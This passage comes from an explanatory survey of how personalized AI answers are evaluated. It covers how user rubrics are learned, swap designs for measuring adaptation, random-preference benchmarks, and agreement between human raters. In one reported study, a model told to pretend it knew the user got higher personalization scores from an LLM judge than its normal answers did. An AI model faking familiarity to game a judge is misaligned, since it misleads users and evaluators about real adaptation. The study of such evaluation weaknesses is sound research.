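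The rubrics themselves appear to count some faults more than once. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited an answer to fail one expert criterion, at least one other criterion in the same rubric also failed 53% of the time. Some of these additional failures may be accidental, since the edits shortened the answers by about 8% and could have removed other useful material.

On balance, the 60% figure is better evidence about the answers than about the rubrics. To settle the question, people who haven't seen the rubric would have to judge which answer is better. The rubric would be at fault if they mostly preferred the physician's answer where the rubric did not, while the labels would be at fault if they often preferred the answer labeled as bad.

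### Where individualized criteria come from

An evaluator can get individualized criteria by asking the person, inventing a persona, or inferring the criteria from something the person has written or rated.

If Nora writes "fewer than 150 words" herself, we have direct evidence that she wants a short answer, but her list may still be incomplete or unclear. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) note in *iRULER* that people without training often write ambiguous criteria, and that evaluators tend to revise their criteria as they see more answers. Their tool scores a user's rubric against a second rubric about what makes a good one, and suggests improvements. In an experiment with 36 people, a language-model judge that the team had checked against experts rated rubrics made with this tool higher than those made with simpler tools. Six other people applied their rubrics to their own writing and then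 revised them. A tool like this can help Nora fix a vague criterion such as "everyday words", but she would still have to notice for herself that she forgot to mention her fixed rate.

The list is complete for an invented persona, because the persona has no wishes beyond those its author gave it. So synthetic users like PrefDisco's are useful for testing whether a model follows the criteria it receives or a judge applies them correctly, but they can't show that any real person wants that combination. In interviews with Balepur and colleagues, real users reported errors that tests with simulated users had missed.

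A rubric inferred from a person's history can include wishes that the person wouldn't think to state. It is a guess, but researchers can test it on material they held back. How much the test proves depends on whether that material shows what the person writes, what they criticize or what satisfies them.

### Learning a rubric from someone's writing

*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) infers criteria from what people write. Its method, PARL, requires a personal rubric to capture the main features of the person's taste (representativeness), contain criteria that hold across the person's past texts (user-consistency), and distinguish the person's own text from a good imitation (discriminativeness).

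A language model reads a sample of someone's past texts and proposes yes-or-no criteria. A judge checks each criterion against every text in the sample and, at the strictest setting, discards any criterion that one text fails. This removes criteria based on accidental features of a single text, but it can also remove wishes that depend on the situation. If Nora wants one worked figure in answers about loans but several in a household budget, the judge would discard both criteria.

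The remaining criteria may be too general, because almost any competent text could meet them. Qiu and colleagues therefore train the rubric-writing model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The reward compares a more recent text by the same person with several models' imitations:

reward = λ · C · S(own) · Πₖ σ(κ(S(own) − S(imitationₖ)))

S is a text's average score on the criteria, C adjusts for the number of criteria, and λ and κ are constants. The function σ turns each lead into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and Π multiplies them over all the imitations. For example, let κ be 10. If the person's text scores 0.90 and two imitations score 0.85 and 0.70, the product is 0.62 × 0.88, or about 0.55. If the rubric is so lenient that all three texts score 1, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This version is called PARL-A. PARL-B leaves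 out S(own), so only the leads matter.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines, using the most recent text from each of more than 5,500 users. A text passed only if it met every criterion in the user's rubric. These are the pass rates for PARL-A:

| Task | User's own text | Best imitation | Model without the user's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
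| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

The rubrics easily separate a user's text from a generic one but barely separate it from the best imitation. With PARL-B, the user's text led the best imitation by 0.3 to 5.4 percentage points. A much larger model without this training did worse. Its rubrics gave the user's text a lead of less than one point on reviews and posts, and put the best imitation ahead on headlines. The larger model also failed to produce a usable rubric for 13% to 18% of users, while PARL-A and PARL-B produced one for at least 99%.

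The consistency requirement also did not always hold. Between 7% and 20% of users' own latest texts failed at least one criterion drawn from their earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some users are inconsistent.

This assumes that a user's own text should score highest. That is plausible when the task is to write in that person's voice, but someone may still want a better review than they would have written. If a model wrote one that the user preferred, the training would discourage any rubric that scored it higher than the user's own. All the competing texts come from models, so a criterion that merely detects human writing would also earn a reward. A headline may also follow a newspaper's house style instead of the journalist's own taste.

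The assumption is much weaker for questions like Nora's. People usually ask a question because they can't write the answer, and what they write may be very different from what they want to read. Victor may avoid formulas in emails to his clients but want one in the answer to his own question. A rubric learned from those emails would penalize an answer that included it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that "only the individual user ultimately defines their own preferences" and describe their method as a stand-in for measuring them.

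### Learning a rubric from comments

Comments on other people's work are closer to what we need, because they show how someone reacts as a reader. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki et al., 2026) starts with drafts that experts have commented on line by line. A language model turns the comments into criteria, each with a description of when it applies and some examples. Another model uses the rubric to predict what the expert said about a passage, and a judge scores the prediction from 0 to 10 against the real comment. The system then revises the criteria behind the failed predictions and repeats the process for ten rounds.

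Over nine tasks, new drafts scored an average of 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the refined one. Most of this improvement came from seven tasks in which a language model had written the comments to match an existing rubric, so the method was recovering criteria that somebody had already put into words. Those tasks gained about 2.4 points on average. The two tasks with real comments gained only 0.73 for essays and 0.42 for research proposals. The comments on proposals all came from a single reviewer, which makes that task the clearest test of one person's criteria, and its gain was the smallest of the nine. Even that gain is uncertain, because the scores without a rubric varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.57.

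For six of the artificial tasks, Yoshida and colleagues could compare the learned rubrics with the original ones. Refinement mainly reduced omissions. It raised a 0–10 score for covering the original criteria by 1.17 and lowered the score for avoiding unnecessary criteria by 0.19.

Comments are also more often complaints than praise. Eight of the nine criteria in the refined rubric for research proposals describe faults. Because the system only receives passages that the expert commented on, the test can't show whether using the rubric would lead to criticism of passages the expert was happy with.

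### Asking the person

Ratings of whole answers avoid that problem, because people also rate answers they like. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026), five volunteers chatted with role-playing characters and rated their satisfaction at every turn, 5,133 in total. A language model wrote a personal rubric from part of each volunteer's ratings. On the remaining conversations, the personal rubrics matched the volunteers' ratings better on average than a general rubric did.

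This is the right standard, because the person who received each reply also judged it. But the judge with the personal rubric also read the volunteer's next message, which can reveal whether they were pleased, while the general rubric applied only to the character's reply. Some of the personal rubric's advantage may come from that extra information. The conversations also took place before the rubrics were written. To compare 16 models with the personal rubrics, the team used new conversations with simulated versions of the five volunteers.

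Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had five experts rank reports that AI research assistants had written in answer to scientific questions. The benchmark's scores rely partly on a model-written rubric for each question, which describes what the question requires rather than what a particular expert wants. The scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with the experts' rankings of individual reports, and between 0.40 and 0.70 with rankings of the research assistants themselves. The correlations were limited partly because the experts agreed with one another only 55% of the time, and one rubric per question can't match readers who disagree. Hwang and colleagues also asked the experts whether each report covered everything they had expected, which is a good way to discover missing criteria.

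None of these studies wrote new answers to satisfy one person's rubric and then asked that person whether the answers satisfied them. New answers matter because a model trying to meet the criteria will find gaps that ordinary answers don't expose, as with the table of three nearly identical rates. For Nora, the evaluators could write several answers that score 20/20 but differ in ways the rubric ignores, such as tone or whether they mention a fixed rate. They could mix these with answers that each miss one criterion and have her rate them all without seeing the scores. If she disliked an answer with full marks, her reasons could reveal a missing criterion. If she was just as happy with an answer that had a small table, the evaluators should remove the penalty for tables.

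## Telling attention to a person's criteria from general quality

Even if Nora's rubric states exactly what she wants, a high score under that rubric alone shows only that the answer meets her criteria, not that the model changed its answer because of them. A short, plain answer with one worked figure scores well even if the model sends the same answer to everyone.

Nora cares about the first question. A developer also cares about the second, because a model that gives everyone the same good answer will let down people with unusual wishes.

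Scores under each person's own rubric sometimes show both how well the answers meet the criteria and whether the model adapted them to each person. Suppose a model sends Nora and Victor the same answer. The shared answer with the highest average score gives the $188, the formula and a table of three rates in fewer than 150 everyday words. It scores 20/20 under Victor's rubric but 12/20 under Nora's, because it loses 5 points for including the table and doesn't earn the 3 points for working through exactly one figure. The average is 0.80, so a model that averages 0.95 over the two must have written them different answers. When two people's rubrics are more alike, one answer can score well under both, so a high average doesn't show whether the model adapted.

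### Scoring each answer under both rubrics

The swap design tests for adaptation directly. Two people give the model the same prompt, each with their own criteria. The model writes an answer for each person, and the judge scores both answers under both rubrics. An answer's own-rubric score uses the criteria of the person who received it, and its other-rubric score uses the other person's.

Here is an invented case. Priya and Tom, whose rubrics conflict less than Nora's and Victor's, ask two models the mortgage question:

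| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's answer under her own rubric | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Tom's answer under his own rubric | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Priya's answer under Tom's rubric | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Tom's answer under Priya's rubric | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average own-rubric score | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average other-rubric score | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Own minus other | 0.40 | 0.05 |

In symbols, if Sᵢ(aₖ) is the score of person k's answer under person i's rubric, the difference is

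D = ½[S₁(a₁) + S₂(a₂)] − ½[S₁(a₂) + S₂(a₁)]

Each rubric appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its harshness cancels, as it does in a comparison of two models under the same rubric. Each answer also appears once with each sign, so any quality that raises an answer's score equally under both rubrics cancels too.

If a model ignores the criteria, its two answers are two attempts at the same prompt, and either could have gone to either person. The expected difference is therefore zero, even with a biased judge, as long as the judge sees only an answer and a rubric. One pair of answers can still differ by chance, so Y's 0.05 might be due to chance too. To account for this, evaluators need many pairs of people or several answers for each person.

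Y's answers to Priya and Tom each scored 0.85 on that person's own criteria. This matches X's average, and Tom's score was slightly higher with Y than with X. The small difference means only that each of Y's answers would have suited the other person almost as well.

The difference also grows when an answer gets worse for somebody who will never read it, so a larger difference isn't necessarily better. Suppose two models both get full marks from Nora and Victor. They send Nora the same explanation of interest rates, which scores 0.30 under Victor's rubric. The first model writes Victor's answer in a few everyday words around the formula and the table, and it scores 0.60 under Nora's rubric. The second writes him a long, technical answer, which scores 0.15 under Nora's. The difference is 0.55 for the first model and about 0.78 for the second, although Victor's rubric has no criterion about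 length or vocabulary.

Overlapping criteria shrink the difference. An answer gets the same verdict on a shared criterion under either rubric, so only the other criteria can separate the two scores. If both rubrics give a share s of their points to common criteria, then

D = (1 − s)d

where d is the difference on the remaining criteria. With d = 0.50, D is 0.30 if the rubrics share 40% of their points and only 0.10 if they share 80%. Two benchmarks can therefore report very different values of D for equally adaptable models.

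Comparisons within one pair of people are safer. If all the weights are positive, d can't exceed 1, so X's difference of 0.40 means at least 40% of the points are not shared. Y's difference on those points is then at most 0.125 (0.05/0.40), so overlap alone can't explain why Y's answers suited both people.

The swap also doesn't show whether having the criteria helped. Testing that requires the same model to answer the prompt without them. If X's generic answer scores 0.60 under each rubric, the criteria improved its average by 0.25. If the generic answer scores 0.85, the criteria didn't improve X's average, even though X changed its answers a lot.

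*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) makes both kinds of comparison. It predicts which of two answers a user will prefer, using a scoring rule fitted to that user, to a randomly chosen other user, or to the whole population. The paper defines the gain from personalization as the accuracy of the user's own rule minus that of the other user's rule. But a user's own rule could easily beat another user's and still be no better than the population's, so the user would gain nothing from it. The paper's other measure, the improvement over the part of the rule that all users share, is a better guide to whether personalization helped.

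*LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on everyday advice based on 12 weeks of a synthetic user's app records. To create each rubric, a language model first answers without the records, then works out which records could improve that answer and turns them into criteria. The rubric therefore leaves out most of what a generic answer would cover. Different users' rubrics should overlap less as a result, but the score reflects little of the answer's general quality.

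### Answers that only look personal

These comparisons depend on judges that recognize when an answer suits someone. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, tested whether a judge would fall for a pretence. They had Qwen-3.5-27B answer 100 prompts normally, then answer them again with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well. A much smaller version of the model answered normally too. None of them had any information about a user. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the answers on a scale described as running from 1 to 10:

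| Answers | Overall quality | Personalization, with no user described | Personalization for a random list of traits | Personalization for an invented persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Large model, pretending to know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Small model | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

The pretence raised all three personalization ratings, even though the judge rated the answers worse overall. Describing a user to the judge made the effect much smaller but did not remove it. The judge also rated the large model as more personal than the small one, so general quality affected its personalization ratings. The persona averages of 0.81 and 0.68 are below the bottom of the stated scale, so some ratings fell outside it, but the difference is in the same direction as in the other comparisons.

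The swap design would catch this trick, because the same empty familiarity would appear in both people's answers. It might not catch an answer to Victor that opens with "As an accountant, you'll know...". If the judge gives credit for the mention of his job under Victor's rubric but not under Nora's, the difference between the two scores grows even though the answer is no more useful.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had five models answer prompts with and without facts about real chatbot users that annotators considered relevant. Several open-weight models, acting as judges, preferred the personalized answers more strongly when they explicitly mentioned the user's traits. Such mentions changed the three human annotators' average rating by only 0.03 on a five-point scale, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated such answers 0.39 lower.

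The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized answers as no better than the generic ones. They weren't the users the answers were personalized for, and those users might have judged differently. But the result shows why evaluators shouldn't assume that personalizing an answer improves it.

Showing the judge what the person has written does not always help either. When Qiu and colleagues gave a judge each user's history and asked for a single rating from 1 to 5, it gave personalized news headlines nearly the same ratings as generic ones.

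### Preferences assigned at random

Spohn and colleagues responded to these problems with a benchmark called Arbitrary Preference Mapping. They assign preferences to synthetic users at random, so neither good writing nor a plausible guess about the user earns points on average.

Ten user attributes describe how someone writes prompts, such as verbose, anxious or enthusiastic. A list of numbers aᵤ describes user u, with +1 for an attribute the user shows, −1 for its opposite and 0 for neither. In the main experiment, each user has a single nonzero attribute. A language model rewrites two ordinary prompts in the user's style, and the rewritten prompts become the user's history, in which the user never states a preference.

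Ten response principles describe the answers. They include persuasive, casual, gentle and elaborate. A matrix C, which the researchers draw at random and keep hidden, turns the user's attributes into preferences about these principles:

pᵤ = C aᵤ

In the main version, C links each attribute to one principle, with a random sign. For example, enthusiastic users want persuasive answers under one draw, but might want answers that are not gentle under another.

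The judge scores each answer y from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows each principle j. The reward adds up these scores Jⱼ(y), weighted by the user's preferences:

r = Σⱼ pᵤⱼ Jⱼ(y)

A system being tested can get feedback on its answers to 4,000 training users and learn from it how writing styles relate to preferences under the current C. It then answers 1,000 new users, given only each user's two prompts. The researchers repeat this with ten different matrices.

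To see how the random signs deal with bias, suppose C links enthusiasm to persuasiveness. Enthusiastic users are then equally likely to want persuasive answers and to want the reverse. With invented scores, the rewards are:

| | Users want persuasion | Users want the reverse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores the user and always scores 8 for persuasiveness | +8 | −8 | 0 |
| Model adapts and scores 8, then 2 | +8 | −2 | +3 |
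| Model adapts, but the judge adds a point to every score | +9 | −3 | +3 |

The general proof is short. Let y₀ be the answer of a model that ignores the user. Its expected reward is

E[r] = Σⱼᵢ E[Cⱼᵢ aᵤᵢ Jⱼ(y₀)] = Σⱼᵢ E[Cⱼᵢ] · E[aᵤᵢ Jⱼ(y₀)] = 0

The second step is valid because the researchers draw C independently of the users, prompts and answers, so the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations. The first factor is zero because positive and negative signs are equally likely. The proof holds for any judge J. Under a slightly stronger symmetry condition, a model that ignores the user also wins exactly half of its comparisons with another such model, if ties count as half a win.

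The proof assumes only that the answer is independent of C, so it also covers a model that reads the user's prompts but relies on stereotypes. For example, a model might be gentle with everyone who sounds anxious, but across many draws, anxious users want the opposite just as often.

The guarantee applies only to the average over draws of C. A persuasive model would look attentive under a single C that happens to favor persuasion. The random signs also can't compensate for a judge that fails to notice differences. If the judge gave every answer an 8 for persuasiveness, the adapting model in the table would also average zero.

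Spohn and colleagues compared each system's answers with unpersonalized answers from the same model and counted wins per loss, leaving out ties:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Examples of what similar users liked and disliked | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Summaries of what similar users preferred | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| A learned code for the user, added to the prompt | 1.00 | – |
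| A classifier that predicts the user's main preference | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| The user's true main preference | 1.64 | 2.88 |

The unpersonalized models had close to 1 win per loss, as the theory predicts. Of the methods that had to infer the preference, the classifier worked best. With Qwen, it had 1.79 wins per loss, which means it won 64% of non-tied comparisons. The ratio rose to 2.21 with a history of four prompts instead of two, so a large part of the difficulty is inferring the preference from so little text. But even with the true preference in its instructions, Qwen lost about a quarter of non-tied comparisons. Some prompts leave little room for style, and an unpersonalized answer sometimes suits the user by chance.

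The drawback of this design is that real people's preferences aren't arbitrary. Anxious people may well be more likely to want gentle answers, and a model that knows this can help them, but that knowledge doesn't help in this test. A high score shows that a system can learn an arbitrary code from thousands of other users and apply it to a new one. A system with a low score might still serve real users well, since their wishes may be easier to guess.

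Nora's case is different again because she can give the model her criteria. The benchmark's users are also much simpler than she is, with one main preference each. The same language model wrote their prompts and judged the answers.

### Giving the model someone else's profile

Few datasets include the same prompt from two people. Researchers can instead keep one person's prompt and standard of success, and give the model another person's profile. If the answer is just as good, its quality didn't depend on having the right person's profile. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) includes such a baseline, building the user's persona from a random other user's profile to control for the presence of persona text.

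A stranger's profile can help because it contains useful examples of the task. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a profile's benefit comes from such examples, using six tasks from LaMP, a set of personalization tests that includes tagging films and writing headlines. Each record in a profile pairs a situation, such as an article, with what the user did, such as the headline they wrote. The study defined benefit as the increase in the log-probability per token (a word or part of one) of the user's real response when the model has the profile, compared with no profile.

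| Profile | Gain over no profile |
|---|---|
| The user's own records | 0.041 |
| Other users' records from similar situations | 0.024 |
| The user's records, with actions and situations mismatched | 0.018 |
| Random other users' records | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 |

Replacing a user's records with those of other people in similar situations kept nearly 60% of the gain, so most of the benefit of having a profile didn't depend on whose it was. The replacement lowered a combined index of task performance only from 100 to 99.1. Liu and colleagues found good matches for 87.5% of the records and left out the rest. They caution that these comparisons don't identify a causal effect of the user's identity.

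A stranger's profile can also do harm, which makes a system look more attentive to the user than it is. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, examined this with an older LaMP task, in which a model sorts news articles into 15 categories after seeing six of the user's earlier articles. A random user's history differs in topic as well as taste, so they tried replacements that were progressively closer to the original:

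| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched for category and similar in content | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| None, in a model trained without them | 77.1% |

A random swap of histories lowers performance by 10.1 percentage points, which overstates how much the model relies on knowing the user. The user's own history improves performance by only 2.3 points over a model that has learned to work without one. The other 7.9 points (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding) reflect the harm done by an irrelevant history. Topic explains much of that harm. Swapping histories that contained only the categories of the six articles, without any text, still lowered performance by 8.7 points.

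Nearly all the users in this test had also appeared in training. In a separate experiment, Romanova and colleagues kept some users out of training. For those users, replacing their history with a random user's still lowered the score by 7.9 points, but replacing it with a similar user's lowered it by only 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. The random swap alone would not have shown how small the second difference was.

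Sorting news leaves less room for personal taste than answering Nora's question, so these figures may understate how much a profile can help on other tasks. The problem with random swaps still applies. Nora and Victor make a good pair because their criteria concern the same question. If the model received their whole chat histories, hers about gardening and his about tax law, swapping them could make the answers worse simply by leading the model off topic.

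### Scoring the task and the preference separately

A person's usual criteria can also conflict with their current request. Suppose Nora normally wants answers under 150 words, but today she asks the model to show every step of a calculation. A rubric based on her usual criteria would still award 4 points for brevity, so a model could earn them by leaving out the steps she asked for.

In *Beyond Preference Following*, Ji, Sun and Lu (2026) built a benchmark around such cases. It has 64 rewriting tasks, such as turning a note about a room change into an announcement. Each task comes with four alternative preferences that relate to the request in different ways. Under one prompt, the judge assesses whether the answer meets the task's requirements and how good it is, without seeing the user's profile. Under another, the judge assesses whether the answer follows the preference, even if it fails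 the task.

Three models did each task with three versions of the user's profile, which gives 576 answers for each kind of preference:

| Preference | What a successful answer does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible with the request | Meets the requirements and follows the preference | 89.1% |
| Competes with a goal of the request but breaks no requirement | Meets the requirements and follows the preference | 70.5% |
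| Conflicts directly with a requirement | Meets the requirements, so can't follow the preference | 91.0% |
| Irrelevant to the request | Meets the requirements without bringing in the preference | 87.7% |

When a preference directly conflicted with the request, the models usually put the request first. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke a requirement while following the preference in 19 of its 192 answers. In one, it paraphrased quotations that the request said should be exact. Gemini-3.5-Flash did this only twice, but it broke requirements 17 times without following the preference. GPT-5.6-luna never broke a requirement while following the preference. A score for the task alone would not distinguish DeepSeek's failures from Gemini's.

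In all 21 cases where a model followed the preference but failed the requirements, the same model had met the requirements when it had no profile. This suggests the profile contributed to the failures, although Ji and colleagues point out that a preference and a failure can occur together without one causing the other.

When the preference merely competed with a goal, following it often made the answer worse. The announcement of the room change was supposed to open with the new room and time, but one user preferred to read the reason for the move first. An answer that follows this preference can include every required fact and still put the information people need too late. Gemini had the highest success rate in these cases, at 76.6%, followed by GPT at 67.7% and DeepSeek at 67.2%. But in the cases where all three succeeded, Gemini's task quality fell by an average of 0.46 points on a five-point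 scale compared with its answers without a profile, while the other two models' scores fell by 0.28 and 0.29.

Success rates can also stay the same while individual results change, as they did when researchers replaced the rubrics for coding tasks. Ji and colleagues added irrelevant personal details to the profile. Among the pairs of answers they could compare, the success rate for competing preferences stayed at 74.7%, but 16.5% of the pairs changed from success to failure or the reverse.

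Ji and colleagues always give the current request priority over the stored preference, which is a sensible default but won't suit every criterion. If Victor used a screen reader that couldn't handle tables, a standing instruction to avoid them might matter more than a casual request for "a neat table". Before scoring the answers, an evaluator has to decide which criteria the current request can override, ideally by asking the person.

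The same separation would improve the mortgage rubrics. Instead of 12/20, Nora's short, plain answer with the wrong figure would score 0 out of 8 for the task and 12 out of 12 for her personal criteria, making the task failure obvious. The $188 criterion is also the only one she shares with Victor, so calculating the own-minus-other difference from the personal criteria alone would keep this overlap from shrinking the difference.

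## How reliably people judge personal criteria

Researchers usually check language-model judges against people, so it matters how consistently people judge personal criteria.

Suppose two outsiders read 20 answers to Nora's question and decide whether each one uses everyday words and explains any financial term. They accept the same 18 answers, so they agree with each other every time. Nora rejects the same two answers they do, but she also rejects six others that use "principal" or "amortization" without explaining it. Each outsider agrees with her on 14 of the 20 answers, or 70%. A month later, she reads the answers again and changes three of her verdicts, so she agrees with herself 85% of the time.

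Most studies measure how much outsiders agree with each other, which doesn't show whether any of them understands Nora's criteria. How consistently Nora judges also limits how well anyone else can match her, because nobody can reliably predict a verdict she might not repeat.

### Do markers agree more with a task-specific rubric?

Education researchers have long studied whether outside markers agree, because two examiners should give the same essay the same mark. Jeong (2015) reports that most studies, including a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby, find that rubrics improve agreement, but that many researchers stress that markers also need training. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, likewise found that rubrics can lead markers to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways. These findings concern rubrics in general and don't show whether a rubric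 written for one task works better than one used across many tasks.

There is good reason to expect people to mark more reliably with a task-specific rubric, because it can leave them less to decide. For an essay about a novel, it can list the passages the student should have found, instead of asking generally for relevant evidence.

Reid, Chiavaroli and Bilszta (2022), in *Assessing a Capstone Research Project in Medical Training*, expected task-specific rubrics to improve agreement too, but found the opposite. Pairs of examiners marked medical students' research projects with a generic rubric for two years and with task-specific rubrics for the next two. The examiners agreed with each other more when they used the generic rubric, and fewer projects went to arbitration because the marks were too far apart. The students also changed over those four years, so the rubrics may not be the only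 cause.

*Appropriate Criteria* (Brookhart, 2018) reviewed 46 studies from higher education and found no link between the type of rubric and its reliability. This evidence is weak because only three of the 51 rubrics were task-specific, and most studies reported good results whatever type of rubric they used. Kappa was 0.41 for detailed task-specific point schemes in electromagnetism and 0.76 for task-specific rubrics for astronomy questions.

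*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies from medical training in which assessors watched simulated procedures and rated them with both a checklist and a global rating scale. A checklist lists the steps of one procedure, while a global rating scale covers broader qualities and can be used for many procedures. Average agreement between raters was almost the same for both.

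Individual studies vary much more. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, eight raters scored videos of 22 doctors in training, and agreed less with the case-specific checklist than with a general scale. Two experts in *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation*, a small study of surgical training, also agreed less with the checklist. But *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* found near-perfect agreement on a list of 22 steps for washing and putting on a gown and gloves. The figures below are all reliability coefficients with a maximum of 1:

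| What the raters assessed | Task-specific checklist | General scale |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated procedures, average of many studies | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Emergency care | 0.30 for correct steps, 0.39 for timely ones | 0.49 for clinical competency |
| Preparing blood vessels for surgery | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Scrubbing, gowning and gloving | 0.99 | – |

This is probably because agreement depends more on what people have to check than on how specific the criterion is. Anyone can see whether a surgeon put on the left glove, but deciding whether a doctor treated an emergency correctly takes judgment. If so, outsiders should easily agree on whether a response meets Nora's word limit but agree much less on whether it uses everyday words, even though both criteria come from her rubric.

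As with the California science test, agreement between raters is only part of reliability. Ilgen and colleagues found that scores on general scales were more consistent across simulated tasks than checklist scores (0.80 versus 0.69), although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. In *Optimizing Inter-Rater Reliability in Foreign Language Constructed-Response Assessments*, the usual agreement statistics were good to excellent for an English writing test, but a generalizability analysis showed that more than 20% of the variance on the most advanced task came from different people doing well on different prompts.

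### What physicians disagree about in HealthBench

HealthBench comes with a large set of physicians' verdicts on individual criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of them, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one answer paired with one criterion, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians. The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of their verdicts and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The variance of the verdicts splits as follows:

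| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criteria | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as disagreement about particular cases and inconsistency in each physician's own judgment. But their statistical model has no term for the case, so real differences between answers also end up in the residual. If one answer clearly tells the patient to go to hospital and another clearly doesn't, two physicians will agree about both, but the difference between the answers still adds to the residual.

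The residual would be about the same size if the physicians had never disagreed. When 77% of verdicts are "met", the variance of the verdicts is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.18, however well the physicians agree. Subtracting the 0.03 attributed to the criteria leaves 0.15, the residual in the table.

The dispute rate gives a better estimate. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance within cases is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree. That rate is about 22%, so the variance from disagreement is 0.11, or roughly 61% of the total. Of this, 0.004 comes from some physicians being harsher overall, and the remaining 0.106 is part of the residual. The other 0.04 or so of the residual comes from differences between cases that the physicians agreed about.

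The same figures give an approximate kappa. Two physicians who each mark 77% of criteria as met would agree by chance 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of the time. They actually agreed on about 77.5% of cases, so

κ ≈ (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

This is low but not unusual for medical judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which the diagnosis of major depression had a kappa of 0.28.

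The physicians differed more in how strictly they applied particular criteria than in their overall strictness. When the analysis let each physician's strictness vary by criterion, these differences accounted for about half of the variance attributed to the criteria in the table.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and they conclude that better rubrics alone won't raise the limit on agreement. This is too pessimistic, because a small share of the variance in a yes-or-no outcome can correspond to a large difference in rates. With an overall dispute rate of 22.7%, a share of 3.9% means the rate has a standard deviation across criteria of √(0.039 × 0.227 × 0.773), or about 8 percentage points. Physicians might dispute one criterion 15% of the time and another 31%, and replacing the second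 with one more like the first would be well worth the effort.

Missing information also had a clear effect. For some of the prompts, a separate group process among physicians had classified the kind of uncertainty involved:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

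Physicians disagreed no more often when medicine had no clear answer than when it did. They can still agree, for example, that a response should admit the uncertainty. But when the prompt left out important information, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high. Some of this difference may come from the criteria, since the comparison doesn't adjust for which criterion the physicians were judging. They disagreed in 30% of cases about seeking context, compared with 19% of cases about expressing uncertainty.

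Nora's question has the same problem, because she doesn't say whether her loan has a fixed rate. If a criterion required "a suitable warning about higher payments", one judge might assume a fixed rate and another a variable one, and they would disagree about the same answer. Telling both judges which type of rate she has would prevent that disagreement.

These results come only from HealthBench's common list of 34 criteria. The analysis was possible because each of these criteria appears with many prompts, which lets researchers separate the criterion's effect from the prompts' effects. But the results don't directly measure how well physicians agree on criteria written for a single prompt. Agreement could be higher on a criterion that requires a particular fact, such as the $188, and lower on one that depends on what a particular patient would find reassuring.

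### Judging on someone else's behalf

The HealthBench physicians applied medical standards that they could be expected to share. Outsiders who judge for Nora have to use her standards, which may differ from their own.

Zhang and colleagues asked three people to do this kind of work for chatbot users they had never met. At each stage, the raters answered a different question:

| Question | Judgments | Kappa |
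|---|---|---|
| Does the conversation support this statement about the user? | 5,949 | 0.31 |
| Should this fact about the user affect the answer to this prompt? | 11,919 | 0.43 |
| Is the personalized answer better than the generic one, and by how much? | 1,101 | 0.31 |

The last figure is a weighted kappa, which penalizes a one-point difference on the five-point scale less than a four-point difference.

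Raters with a kappa of 0.43 can still disagree often about the facts that matter. Each rater considered only about 20% of the facts relevant, so two raters would agree by chance 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A kappa of 0.43 then corresponds to about 82% agreement, mostly on facts that both considered irrelevant. When one rater considered a fact relevant, another agreed only about 54% of the time.

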